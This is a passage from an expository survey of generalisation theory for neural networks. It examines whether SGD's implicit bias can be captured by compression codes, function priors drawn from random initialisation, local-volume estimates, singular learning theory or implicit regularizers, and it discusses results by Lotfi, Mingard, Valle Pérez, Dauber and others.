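Lotfi and colleagues obtained a bound of 58.2% on CIFAR-10, the first non-vacuous bound for that dataset that did not use part of the data to choose the prior.

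The ImageNet result shows how much such a bound can depend on damage done by the compression. By the square-root formula, 46.3 KB adds only about 0.33 to the training error, and the bound Lotfi and colleagues used is normally at least as tight. For the bound to be near 94%, the compressed network must therefore misclassify more than half of its training images. The bound applies to this poor network, whose description is short because training was confined to a small subspace, and not to the network that ordinary SGD would have found with all directions available. They leave open whether the performance of uncompressed networks can be bounded through that of compressed ones.

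They also shuffled the labels of CIFAR-10, and the bound rose to 100% for every subspace size. With few directions the network could not fit the labels, and with enough directions to fit them its description became longer than the data. No code could have avoided this, because all the random labels can be recovered from the images and a network that reproduces them. On average, the network's description must therefore be at least as long as the list of labels. With ten classes, each label takes 3.32 bits, and the square-root formula then gives a margin of 1.07 for any number of images.

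Lotfi and colleagues also tested the role of SGD more directly by replacing it with full-batch gradient descent, which uses every example at every step and so removes the randomness of small batches. On MNIST the best bounds were 11.55% with SGD and 11.20% with full batches. On CIFAR-10, with a different architecture from the one that gave the 58.2%, they were 74.68% and 75.3%. Lotfi and colleagues conclude that SGD's implicit biases may help but are not necessary for understanding why networks generalise. The random batches, at least, made little difference to how well the networks could be compressed. But the two methods could still tend to find different functions with similar code lengths, and these bounds would not show the difference.

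This code may also rank networks differently from how well they generalise in practice. Lotfi and colleagues report that their bounds favour models with fewer parameters, although larger models tend to generalise better. They suggest that better, nonlinear compression might reverse this. They also stress that they claim only that compressibility implies generalisation, not the converse.

### Language models

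A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. This loss has no upper limit, but the bounds above assume one. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2024), Lotfi and others therefore smoothed the model's predictions so that no token's probability can fall below a fixed minimum, as Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain explain in *Bound to Disagree* (2026). To shorten the descriptions, Lotfi and others used a method they called SubLoRA, which combines random subspaces with low-rank adapters, small trainable matrices added to a network's fixed weights.

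Smoothing can still leave a large margin, because the margin is multiplied by the range of the loss. If every prediction mixes in 0.1% of a uniform guess over 50,000 tokens, the loss can reach 17.7 nats. An 8,000-bit model with 50,000 independent examples would then have a margin of about 4.2 nats instead of 0.24. A uniform guess has a loss of 10.8 nats, so a bound with this margin can still be informative if the training loss is low. The tokens in a text also depend on one another, so the simple formula does not hold if each token is counted as an independent example.

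In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) bound the generalization gap for models whose size and amount of training data are balanced to give the lowest loss for a given computing budget. They use a martingale inequality, which applies to sequences where each step may depend on earlier ones. The bound has three components: the number of parameters per token, the variance of the loss, and the error from quantizing the parameters at a fixed number of bits.

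In this regime the number of parameters per token stays constant as models grow. If a model has 20 training tokens per parameter and we store each parameter in 4 bits, the description takes 0.2 bits per token at any model size. Finzi and colleagues find that the loss variance and the quantization error both fall with size, so larger models should have smaller generalisation gaps. This is consistent with the preference for small models in the image experiments, where the number of training examples stayed the same as the model grew.

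They link the falling quantization error to the amount of information in the weights. They argue that as models get larger, the rate at which they absorb new information grows more slowly than their capacity, so each parameter needs to hold less of it. This result is relevant to SGD's bias because it concerns large models trained at full size, not in a small subspace. Still, a code with a fixed number of bits per parameter gives all models of the same size the same description length. It can show that a trained model still works after rounding, but not which of the possible sets of rounded weights SGD prefers.

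### Carrying the guarantee over to the original network

Bazinet and colleagues found a way to certify a network that nobody has compressed. Let f be the original network and h a compressed one, the *surrogate*. Whenever f misclassifies an input, either h misclassifies it too or the two networks give different labels. Hence

error of f ≤ error of h + rate at which f and h disagree.

A compression bound limits the first term on the right. The second term doesn't involve the correct labels, so a researcher can estimate it on unlabelled inputs that neither network was trained on. If f and h agree on all of 10,000 such inputs, then with 99% confidence they disagree on at most 0.05% of new ones.

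Their compressed surrogates, made with SubLoRA, gave these results for a convolutional network on MNIST and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate's description | 0.04 KB | 0.03 KB |
| Error bound for the surrogate | 2.45% | 20.15% |
| Error bound for the original network | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| Measured test error of the original network | 0.50% | 5.84% |

The method requires no change to the original network or its training. But a description of 0.03 KB is only about 240 bits, far too few to describe an image classifier. Bazinet and colleagues had first trained the surrogates on 20% of the training set for MNIST and 50% for CIFAR-10. The 240 bits describe only the later adjustments, which on CIFAR-10 improved the surrogate marginally or not at all. Nearly everything the surrogate had learned was already in its starting weights, which the description length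 doesn't count.

They applied the same idea to two language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, which classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative. The surrogates were trained to reproduce the original models' labels, and their descriptions took about 2 KB on top of publicly available pretrained weights. On a loss that cannot exceed 0.18, the bound for the original DistilBERT model was 0.059 and its measured loss was 0.012. For GPT-2, the bound was 0.152 and the measured loss was 0.010. The GPT-2 bound was much weaker because the surrogate matched the original model less closely.

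Disagreement bounds therefore resolve the complaint that compression certifies the wrong network. They don't show that SGD's network f is simple, because the calculation doesn't use its description length. A very complex f gets the same guarantee as a simple one if it agrees with the surrogate h equally often. Bazinet and colleagues got the tightest bounds in their study, 1.78% on MNIST and 17.36% on CIFAR-10, from surrogates with no short description, which they trained on a random part of the data and tested on the rest.

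### Simple in which code?

All of these results depend on a code that someone chose. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* presents the resulting objection in general form. Since any prior can be turned into a code that gives more probable models shorter descriptions, every prior is a simplicity prior in its own code. Someone who knew SGD's output distribution could build a code from it, and in that code SGD would favour short descriptions by construction. "SGD prefers simple networks" is an empirical claim only once we have fixed the code without consulting SGD. (The same goes for claims that one goal is simpler than another, and so more likely to emerge from training.)

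The paper illustrates the difficulty with an unknown function on the whole numbers from 0 to 18, which maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. We want its value at 0. With arithmetic modulo 19, at least two functions fit all three points. The obvious guess, f₁(x) = x, gives 0, while f₂(x) = x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 gives 9. We can't choose between them by preferring the function from the smaller family. f₁ is one of 361 straight lines, and f₂ is one of the 361 functions formed by adding a straight line to x³ − 4x². Unless we rely on our intuitions about which family is natural, nothing in the mathematics favours f₁.

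Kolmogorov complexity reduces this freedom but doesn't remove it. A program written in one language can run in another with an interpreter in front of it, so the complexities in the two languages differ by at most the length of an interpreter. That difference hardly matters for a huge object, but it can decide which of two networks is more probable. Suppose A takes 5,000 bits in one language and B takes 5,010, so that A is about 1,000 times more probable. A second language with a ready-made command for part of B might describe B in 4,990 bits and leave A at 5,000, which reverses the odds. With 50,000 examples, the bound's margin is still about 0.19 for either network in either language. The choice of language can therefore change which network the prior treats as the one SGD prefers while barely changing the bound.

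*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* responds by comparing how accessible different functions are to us. It measures accessibility by program length on a computer that can consult everything known before the new data arrive, which the paper calls an *information vantage point*. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but a one-line command can download it, so it is highly accessible to someone with an internet connection. From our vantage point, the straight line f₁ needs only a short program. A program that singled out f₂ before we saw the three points would have to contain information equivalent to those points.

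The paper supports this choice with a theorem about Solomonoff induction, which predicts by averaging over all programs and giving shorter ones more weight. A rival predictor can achieve a much lower total log loss than Solomonoff induction only if its code contains information about the data that is unavailable from the given vantage point. A second theorem shows that no short program can be expected to create such information, so nobody can reliably design a much better predictor from what is already known.

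The choice of reference weights can matter a lot in practice. When Lotfi and colleagues described their CIFAR-10 network relative to weights pretrained on ImageNet, instead of random starting weights, the bound fell from 58.2% to 35.1%. Both priors were legitimate and used short descriptions, but they differed in which weights the receiver of the description already had.

This reply gives a reason why an ideal predictor *should* prefer one family of codes, but whether SGD weighs networks in this way is an empirical question. Solomonoff induction has unlimited computing time, so it can use a short program that takes a billion years to run, whereas SGD has to reach its network in a limited number of steps. The theorem also covers only log loss. If loss is instead the number of wrong predictions, the paper describes a sequence on which the universal predictor gets every bit wrong, while a rule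 that always guesses the same bit gets at least half of them right. The paper cites evidence that simple functions take up disproportionately large regions of weight space, but leaves open whether this extends to all short programs and what it implies for practical optimisation.

### Predicting which features a network learns

A description-length account of SGD can be tested if it makes predictions about training before training takes place. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, derive such a prediction from the total cost of sending a set of labels to someone who already has the inputs. The sender first describes a model and then uses its predictions to encode the labels:

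total cost = bits for the model + N × average bits per label,

where N is the number of examples. The better the model predicts, the fewer bits each label takes.

A complex model can therefore require a large dataset before it shortens the total description. If it takes 900 bits more to describe than a simple model but saves 0.3 bits per label, it gives the shorter total description beyond 900/0.3 = 3,000 examples. If networks behave like optimal compressors, they should switch from the simple feature to the complex one at about this point.

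A fixed prior is compatible with such a switch. The simple model keeps its 900-bit advantage throughout, but each new training example adds to the evidence against it. This case doesn't require SGD to change its preferences between models that fit *equally* well.

Marty and colleagues tested the prediction on modified images of handwritten digits. A network had to decide whether each digit was smaller or greater than 5, and it could use three clues: the digit's shape, its colour, and a small watermark in the last column of pixels. The colour was easy to use but matched the label in only some of the settings from which the images came. The watermark was highly informative to a network that had learned many arbitrary patterns.

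To measure how many bits it takes to describe a model that uses a particular clue, they trained networks on data in which only that clue was informative. They then added up the extra loss on new examples before the network had fully learned the clue, a method that belongs with codes that replay training. The total is small for clues that the network learns quickly. For each version of the task, they calculated the dataset size at which the shortest description switches from one clue to another, and compared it with the size at which networks trained on all the clues switched.

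The predicted switching points were close to the observed ones, with a correlation of 0.976. In one set of experiments, networks relied on colour when data were scarce and on shape when data were plentiful, and they switched sooner when colour predicted the label less reliably. In another, they switched from shape to watermarks, and did so later when the bank of patterns was larger. The networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden change. Marty and colleagues attribute this difference to their assumption that each candidate model uses a single clue, when a real network can combine several.

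The experiments also show that a preference for short descriptions can hurt. A network that relies on colour does well only while colour matches the label. Marty and colleagues cite earlier studies by Geirhos, Teney and others that found the same problem with simple but unreliable features. In the watermark experiments, the preference helped at first by keeping networks reliant on the digit's shape, until there were enough data to justify the longer description needed to memorise the patterns. Whether the simplest adequate feature is the right one depends on the task, so a prior that describes SGD's bias well could still be a poor guide to which model is best.

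These results are the most direct evidence here that code length can predict what a network learns, but the code comes from the learner itself. Marty and colleagues measured a clue's code length by training the same kind of network on that clue alone. The result is still a real prediction, because the speed at which a network learns each clue alone need not have determined which one it learns when several are available. However, it does not test Kolmogorov complexity, or any code fixed without running the learner. A clue that a one-line program can describe could still have a long code by this measure if networks learn it slowly.

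## Does the distribution of random networks already contain SGD's bias?

A description-length prior requires us to choose a code, but random networks give us a prior without that choice. The *function prior* P(f) is the probability that a network computes the function f when we draw its weights at random, as at the start of training. It depends on the architecture and on how we draw the weights, but not on the training data, so it is a valid PAC-Bayes prior. If it is also faithful, the architecture already determines which well-fitting functions are likely, and SGD adds no further bias.

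### Why random networks favour simple functions

Take a single unit with seven inputs, each 0 or 1, that outputs 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs is positive and 0 otherwise. If the weights are independent and each is equally likely to be positive or negative, all seven are negative with probability 1/128, and the unit then outputs 0 for every input. The 128 possible inputs can be labelled in 2^128 ways, so a labelling picked uniformly at random would be all zeros with probability about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. This function is far more common among random units because many weight settings compute it.

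*Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) measured the same effect in a network with seven such inputs, two hidden layers of 40 neurons and one output. They drew up to ten billion weight settings and counted how often each function appeared. The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(88.7 × r), which gives the most common one about 1% and the thousandth about 0.001%. If this rule held for all 2^128 functions, their probabilities would span 39 orders of magnitude. A sample of ten billion covers only about ten of these, so the rest is extrapolation. Drawing the weights from a different distribution hardly changed the curve of probability against rank.

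The common functions were also simple. Valle Pérez and his co-authors explain this with a bound from algorithmic information theory,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K̃(f) + b),

where K̃(f) is a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, such as how far a compressor can shorten the list of the function's outputs, and a and b depend on the architecture but not on f. Each extra unit of complexity lowers the ceiling by a factor of 2^a. A complex function therefore can't be common, though a simple one may still be rare. The bound also doesn't prove that a given architecture has any bias, only that a bias, if there is one, must take this form. That is why the counting experiment matters.

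### A PAC-Bayes bound that assumes faithfulness

Let F be the set of functions that fit the training data. If the posterior is the function prior restricted to F, its KL is simply ln(1/P(F)), where P(F) is the probability that a random network fits the data. Valle Pérez and colleagues put this into a PAC-Bayes bound for zero training error:

−ln(1 − true error) ≤ [ ln(1/P(F)) + ln(2n/δ) ] / (n − 1).

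With 50,000 examples, 95% confidence and P(F) = e^−5000, the right side is (5,000 + 14.5)/49,999 = 0.1003, so the true error is at most 9.5%.

Drawing random networks until one fits thousands of images is infeasible, so Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated P(F) with a *Gaussian process*, a distribution over functions that we can write down exactly and that random networks approach as their layers widen. The resulting bounds were fairly tight and followed the true error on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

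These bounds apply to a network drawn at random from those that fit the training data, but the networks being studied were trained with SGD. To apply the bounds to them, Valle Pérez and colleagues explicitly but informally assume that SGD "samples the zero-error region close to uniformly". This amounts to assuming that the function prior is faithful to SGD's bias, which a tight bound can't confirm.

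### Counting the functions that SGD finds

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested the assumption by estimating both sets of probabilities. Their main experiment used a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, trained on 10,000 images to tell even digits from odd ones. They counted two trained networks as the same function if both gave the same labels to all 100 test images. That leaves 2^100, or about 10^30, possible functions that fit the training set.

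To estimate SGD's probabilities, they trained the network a million times from new random weights, stopped each run after the first pass with no training errors, and counted how often each labelling of the test images appeared. For random networks, they conditioned the corresponding Gaussian process on the training data and drew a million functions from it.

The two sets of frequencies typically agreed to within a factor of ten for the most common functions. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability in both cases. The average function has a probability of 10⁻³⁰, so both methods concentrated on the same tiny fraction of the possible functions.

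Whether a factor of ten matters depends on the purpose. If two distributions never differ by more than a factor of ten, the KL divergence between them is at most ln 10, or 2.3 nats, which hardly affects a PAC-Bayes bound. But a function with a prior probability of 0.1% could then turn up in 1% of training runs, which would matter to someone worried about that function.

The comparison also covers only functions common enough to appear in a sample. About 2.3% of the SGD runs ended at functions that the million Gaussian-process draws never produced, and we can't tell from those draws how much rarer these functions are under the prior. Mingard and colleagues also couldn't distinguish networks that agree on the 100 test images but differ elsewhere. Doubling the number of test images roughly squares the number of runs the comparison needs.

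They found similar, though sometimes looser, agreement for four variants of SGD and for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, a recurrent network on film reviews, and a small network on ionosphere measurements. Some of the looseness may come from the further approximation they needed for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. With squared loss, they could sample the Gaussian process directly.

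In one comparison, the function prior matched SGD better than the *neural tangent kernel*, a theory of training that approximates gradient descent on an infinitely wide network with infinitely small steps. The functions from the neural tangent kernel accounted for 65.8% of SGD's runs, while those from the Gaussian process, which involves no gradient descent, accounted for 97.7%. Mingard and colleagues suspect that the infinitely small steps explain the kernel's lower figure.

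### When the match breaks down

Mingard and colleagues explain why SGD might match random sampling even though it follows gradients. Each function occupies a region of weight space, and the region's volume determines the function's probability under random sampling. Each function also has a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which SGD reaches it. If the volumes differ by many orders of magnitude, functions with larger volumes probably have larger basins too, even if SGD distorts the basins' sizes somewhat.

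This account implies that the match should get worse when the volumes are more equal. Mingard and colleagues tested this by randomising 20% of the training labels, which flattens the distribution over functions that fit. (They used 50 test images here instead of 100.)

| | Correct labels | 20% random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Average test error after training | 1.88% | 13.4% |
| Average test error under random sampling | 1.61% | 5.80% |
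| Share of training runs ending at functions that both methods found | 97.7% | 24.3% |
| Share of random draws giving functions that both methods found | 99.96% | 99.3% |

With the noisy labels, three quarters of the training runs ended at functions that random sampling never produced, and the trained networks made more than twice as many errors. Training still found almost all the functions that are likely under the prior, but it also found many that are rare under it. The function prior is therefore close to faithful on one training set and far from faithful on another, even for the same kind of network. This counts against its generality, the requirement that one prior should work for any data.

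Not all random networks are biased toward simple functions. Yang and Salman, cited by Mingard and colleagues, found that tanh networks lose this bias as they get deeper if their random weights have a large enough variance. The function prior then approaches a uniform distribution, so SGD would get little bias from it.

### One prior for many ways of training

The function prior doesn't change with the batch size or the learning rate (the size of SGD's steps), so it can't account for anything that depends on them. In one set of experiments, Mingard and colleagues trained the digit network with Adam, a common variant of SGD, and with cross-entropy loss. The average test error was 1.13% with batches of 32 images, 2.20% with 128 and 2.67% with 512. When they quadrupled the learning rate for batches of 512, the error fell to 2.14%, and the probabilities of the most common functions came very close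 to those for batches of 128.

These last two settings have the same ratio of learning rate to batch size. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima* (Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta, 2026) builds a theory on this ratio. Small batches make each gradient a noisy estimate, and a larger learning rate amplifies the noise. Under the paper's assumptions, the noise makes SGD exponentially more likely to settle at flat solutions, where small changes to the weights raise the loss only slightly. The paper measures flatness relative to how strongly each change in the weights affects the predictions, so rescaling the weights without changing the function leaves the measure unchanged.

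Their own tests support only part of the theory. The noise had the predicted shape, but the derivation also requires its size to be exactly proportional to the ratio, and it wasn't. Mingard and colleagues also found the opposite effect of batch size with squared loss, where larger batches gave lower test error. So the ratio alone doesn't determine SGD's bias.

The scale of the starting weights makes the problem for the function prior more serious. *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang et al., 2023) argues that SGD contributes little to generalisation. Its Guess and Check procedure draws random weights until a network fits the training data. After normalising for the size of the weights, these networks had test errors similar to those of SGD-trained networks with a similar loss.

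Peleg and Hein traced this result to the starting weights in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024). Chiang and others drew every weight uniformly between −1 and 1, a wide range for such a network. Large weights produce large outputs, so once the network classifies an image correctly, the loss on that image is close to zero and the gradient nearly vanishes. SGD then stalls while some images are still close to the boundary between the classes.

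Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 small convolutional networks on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With large starting weights, SGD's average test accuracy was 83.6%, almost the same as the 82.8% for Guess and Check. With a standard initialization, SGD reached 96.3%. Guess and Check didn't improve, because multiplying all the weights in a layer of these ReLU networks by a positive number scales the outputs without changing the predicted labels.

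Large and small starting weights therefore define the same prior over functions, but SGD reaches quite different functions from them, so the prior can't be faithful to both. If it describes the badly initialized training fairly well, it misses most of what properly initialized training does on this task.

Peleg and Hein also varied the networks' width and depth. Wider networks generalized better under SGD but about equally well under Guess and Check, so they attribute the gain from width to SGD. Deeper networks generalized worse under both, which suggests that the architecture is the cause.

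These results seem to contradict those of Mingard and colleagues. Finite width is unlikely to be the main reason for the disagreement. Peleg and Hein object that the Gaussian-process approximation is exact only for infinitely wide networks and so doesn't apply to practical ones, but in their own experiments SGD's advantage over random sampling grew as the networks got wider. The amount of data seems a more likely reason. Mingard and colleagues trained on 10,000 images in their main experiment, and the match became closer as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000. With 16 images, far more functions fit and their volumes are probably less unequal, which leaves more room for SGD's own bias. Guess and Check can't settle the matter on large training sets, because a random labelling fits 16 images with probability 1 in 65,536, and each further image halves that.

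### What theory says about width and depth

In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved that Guess and Check generalizes worse than gradient descent in a case of matrix factorization. They believe this is the first such proof. In matrix factorization, the learner has to reconstruct a table of numbers from a few measurements, such as some of its entries. The true table has low rank, meaning its rows are combinations of a few basic rows. The "network" is a product of matrices, and training adjusts the matrices until their product agrees with the measurements.

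They show that as the matrices get wider, Guess and Check deteriorates until it does no better than a single random draw that ignores the data. With two linear layers, each entry of the product is a sum with as many random terms as the layer is wide. With enough terms, the entries behave like independent Gaussian variables, so knowing some of them doesn't help predict the others. Earlier work had established that gradient descent from small starting weights does recover the table.

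Greater depth has the opposite effect. For linear networks with normalized Gaussian weights, Alexander and colleagues prove that Guess and Check approaches perfect generalization as the number of layers grows. Long products of random matrices are close to rank one, so a random draw already has the kind of structure the task requires.

The result on width shows that random sampling can't replace gradient descent in general, but that result may not apply to images. In matrix factorization, the test directions are orthogonal to all the training measurements, so similarity to the training examples doesn't help. With images, a wide random network still tends to give similar inputs the same label, and a Gaussian process can generalize from that.

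In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) prove a positive result for random sampling. They draw the weights of a ReLU network of width W and depth D uniformly from all the settings (up to some maximum size) that fit the data. If a much smaller network, of width w and depth d, could also explain the data, then the large network's error is at most w·d·W·D/n, up to constants and logarithms, where n is the number of examples.

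The proof embeds the small network in the large one. In each layer, w neurons reproduce the small network and must be almost unaffected by the other W − w. This constrains roughly w × W weights per layer. With w = 10, W = 1,000 and D = 10, about 100,000 of the ten million weights matter, and the others can take almost any value. The weight settings that reproduce the small network therefore take up a large volume compared with those that fit the data by accident. The extra factor d arises because the weights that matter can't be set exactly, and errors can build up from layer to layer. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the bound for d = 3 becomes informative somewhere above 300,000 examples.

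Madhow and Wang also allow some wrong labels. If a constant fraction ε of the labels is wrong, the error is at most of order W × ε, where W is the network's width, again up to logarithms and for networks whose depth grows with the data. For a width of 1,000 and 1% wrong labels, W × ε is 10, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 1.

This theorem shows that under these conditions the function prior, restricted to functions that fit the training data, already generalizes, so good test performance needs no further bias from the optimizer. The theorem does not involve SGD, so it leaves open whether SGD reaches these functions with the same probabilities.

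### The volume around one trained network

Training a million copies of a language model and counting the results is infeasible. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) instead starts from one trained model and estimates the probability that randomly drawn weights would land near it. Scherlis and Belrose move away from the trained weights in a random direction until the model's predictions differ from the original ones by an average KL divergence of 0.01 nats, and repeat this in many directions. The distances define a region of nearly equivalent models. The *local volume* is the probability of that region under the initialization distribution.

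The region is extremely long in a few directions and thin in most others. Randomly sampled directions rarely align with the long ones, so an estimate based on them is almost always millions of orders of magnitude too small. Scherlis and Belrose improve the estimate by sampling flatter directions more often, using quantities that Adam already records during training. They say it is still unclear how accurate the improved estimates are.

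Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, has an estimated local volume of 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million. A posterior confined to this region, with probability spread in proportion to the prior, has a KL of about 830 million nats. With this KL, the square-root bound would require about 1.7 billion independent examples to reach a margin of one half. As a description length, the KL is about 39 bits per weight, which is longer than the 32 bits per weight of an ordinary file.

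Pythia's local volume shrank quickly early in training and then more steadily, which is consistent with the model needing a longer description as it learns more. Scherlis and Belrose also compared two image classifiers on CIFAR-10. They trained one normally and "poisoned" the other by rewarding it for doing badly on a separate set of images while still fitting the training set. The poisoned network ended with a smaller local volume, although its volume was larger for much of training, until about step 30,000.

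This agrees with the idea that networks that generalize badly take up less of the weight space. But the two networks were trained to minimise different losses, so SGD didn't choose between them. The volume around a network also isn't the probability that training reaches it. Scherlis and Belrose think training probably doesn't sample exactly from the Bayesian posterior. They defend the weaker claim that SGD reaches each low-loss basin roughly in proportion to its prior volume. They suggest testing this by measuring the region of *starting* weights from which training leads to a given behaviour, which would almost directly give SGD's probability of producing that behaviour.

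### Volume in singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe, also studies volume near a solution, but it asks how fast the volume shrinks as we tighten the limit on the loss. If V(ε) is the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum, then for small ε

V(ε) is roughly proportional to ε^λ,

where λ is the *learning coefficient*. In an ordinary model with N weights, λ is N/2. It is smaller when some changes to the weights leave the function the same.

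Two weights are enough to show the difference. If the loss is a² + c², the region where it is below 0.0001 is a small disc with an area of 0.0003, and λ is 1. If the loss is (a·c)², either weight can be large as long as the other is close to zero. Within the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, the region is a cross with an area of 0.22, and λ is only 1/2. (Such flat directions also conflict with the theory of Ahmed and colleagues, which assumes that every change to the weights near a minimum affects the predictions.)

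The learning coefficient λ enters a PAC-Bayes bound through the Gibbs posterior. With n examples, this posterior concentrates on a region whose prior probability is roughly n^−λ, so its KL divergence from the prior is about λ × ln n. For λ = 500 and 50,000 examples, that is about 5,400 nats. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) derives explicit finite-sample bounds in which λ is the only measure of complexity. These bounds shrink faster with more data than the square-root bound.

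A code length depends on the volume of the region around a solution, while the learning coefficient λ describes only how that volume changes with the level of loss. Suppose two solutions have the same λ, but the region around one is 2^1000 times smaller at every level of loss. Describing that solution takes 1,000 more bits, and random sampling would hardly ever pick it over the other. This difference matters less as n goes to infinity, because λ × ln n keeps growing while the 1,000 bits stay fixed, but for a real training set it can determine which solution the prior favours.

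Scherlis and Belrose compared their estimates for Pythia with this theory by varying the permitted difference in predictions. The volume shrank with an exponent of N/2, as it would for an ordinary model, whereas studies of the learning coefficient find smaller exponents. They suspect the exponents differ because they measured changes in predictions instead of training loss, or because they weighted the volume by a Gaussian prior.

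### A prior built from symmetries

The function prior gives each function the total probability, at initialization, of all the weight settings that compute it. Aladrah and Anselmi construct their prior in two steps, using the geometry of those settings and a result about noisy training. In a small regression task, their prior cut the KL by 40.69% and the bound by 21.40%.

The first step, the quotient, treats all pairs (a, c) with the same product as a single coefficient w = a·c, so differences between equivalent weights no longer add to the KL. This step doesn't specify how probable each coefficient should be.

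The second step is a volume correction. Aladrah and Anselmi represent each coefficient w by the balanced pair, in which a and c have the same size. In an earlier analysis of noisy training by Aladrah and others, the long-run probability of each balanced pair includes a geometric factor, which is proportional to 1/√|w| in this model. Aladrah and Anselmi multiply a neutral Gaussian prior by this factor. Relative to the neutral prior, a coefficient of 0.01 gets ten times as much weight as a coefficient of 1, so the new prior favours functions with many coefficients close to zero.

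The true function in their test had 64 coefficients, three of them nonzero. The correction lowered the average KL from 586 to 347 nats and the bound from 0.128 to 0.100. But a prior that favours small coefficients suits this target whatever SGD's bias is, so part of the gain may come from that match. The gain also depends on the neutral prior, whose standard deviation was 20 although no true coefficient was larger than 1.2. With a standard deviation of 1, the correction lowered the KL by about 150 nats instead of about 240.

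In the second test, on an attention layer, the average KL fell by 1.09%, from 2,288 to 2,263 nats, and the bound fell by 0.43%. Aladrah and Anselmi attribute the small gain to the small number of symmetries, since the correction acts along 8 directions while the KL covers 384 weights. When the neutral prior had a standard deviation of 0.75 or less, the correction increased the KL.

The geometric factor is the same for any amount of training noise, so this prior explains no better than the function prior why changing the batch size or learning rate leads SGD to different functions.

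## Can any prior fixed in advance describe SGD on every problem?

The function prior came close to SGD on correctly labelled digits but was far off when a fifth of the labels were random. A better prior might have matched SGD in both cases. However, several theorems construct, for any fixed prior, problems on which it must fail. Some of these theorems are about regularizers, which are closely related to priors.

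### From penalties to priors

A regularizer is a function r(w) that assigns a penalty to every setting w of the weights. Regularized training minimises the training loss plus a multiple of r(w), so among weights that fit equally well it picks those with the lowest penalty. If SGD behaves as though it minimised such a penalty, r is its *implicit regularizer*. For example, in linear regression with squared loss, gradient descent from zero weights finds the zero-loss weight vector with the smallest norm, or length.

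We can turn a penalty r(w) into a prior by making P(w) proportional to exp(−r(w)/τ) for some positive constant τ. Lowering the penalty by τ ln 10 makes the probability density ten times higher. If r is the squared norm, P is a Gaussian centred on zero. We can also turn a prior into a penalty by taking −ln P(w).

The connection is loose, though. A penalty only ranks the weights, whereas a prior also needs a value for τ, which determines how much more probable the better-ranked weights are. The weights with the highest density may also have very little of the total probability. A Gaussian over 471,000 weights peaks at its centre, but almost every draw lands about 686 standard deviations away. A constant penalty is useless as a regularizer, but the corresponding flat prior is legitimate and may give a good bound. So even if no regularizer describes SGD, a PAC-Bayes bound for SGD could still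 be tight.

### Two losses with the same solutions

In *Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?*, Dauber, Feder and colleagues (2020) looked for an implicit regularizer in stochastic convex optimization, where each example defines a convex, bowl-shaped loss over the weights. The learner tries to minimise the expected loss, which is the average over the whole data source. SGD starts at zero, takes one step per example and returns the average of the weights along its path. If the weights stay within a distance of 1 from zero and no loss has a slope above 1, SGD with a suitable step size comes, on average, within 1/√T of the lowest possible expected loss, where T is the number of examples. For 10,000 examples, 1/√T is 0.01.

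SGD therefore generalizes here. Shalev-Shwartz and others had already shown that on some convex problems, a learner that picks arbitrary weights with the lowest training loss fails to generalize, but one that adds a suitable penalty succeeds. One might naturally suspect, then, that SGD has a hidden penalty too.

Dauber and colleagues rule out a single penalty for all problems with a two-weight construction. The loss is zero on the short segment from (0, 1) to (0.024, 1) and grows with the squared distance from it. The first version uses ordinary distance, and SGD moves straight up from the origin to (0, 1), the nearest solution. The second uses a skewed distance, in which a displacement (x, y) has squared length x² + xy + y². The direction of steepest descent at the origin is then up and to the right. SGD drifts right, then moves straight up, and settles at (0.024, 1).

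Both losses have the same solutions, so a penalty that explained both results would have to be lowest at both ends of the segment. A strongly convex penalty, such as the squared norm, has only one lowest point on any segment, so it cannot explain both results. Dauber and colleagues rotate the segment and change its length and height to extend the result to every penalty that varies away from the origin, except some pathological ones that a tiny change in the weights would undo. For each such penalty, there is a problem on which SGD returns weights with a higher penalty than some others that fit at least as well.

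We can apply the same construction to priors without using penalties. SGD ends in a small region around one end of the segment for the first loss and in one around the other end for the second. A fixed prior cannot favor a different region for each loss, so it cannot be both faithful and general here.

The PAC-Bayes bound stays tight. If the prior divides its probability equally between the two regions, the KL term is only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, larger than if the prior puts all of it on the right region. The examples within each problem are also identical, so SGD's training loss equals its true loss and there is no generalization gap.

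### A single ReLU neuron

Dauber and colleagues designed their losses to produce this result, but it also occurs in one of the smallest possible neural networks. In *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, Vardi and Shamir (2020) studied a single ReLU neuron, which outputs w·x if that is positive and 0 otherwise. They trained it from zero weights by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

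The training set has three inputs, (3, −1, 0), (4, 2, 0) and (0, γ, γ), with labels 16, 18 and 0, where γ is a number we can choose. Any weights of the form (5, −1, s) with s ≤ 0 fit all three examples exactly, whatever γ is. But the s that training reaches depends on γ. It is 0 for γ = 0, about −0.04 for γ = 1, −0.11 for γ = 2 and −0.21 for γ = 5.

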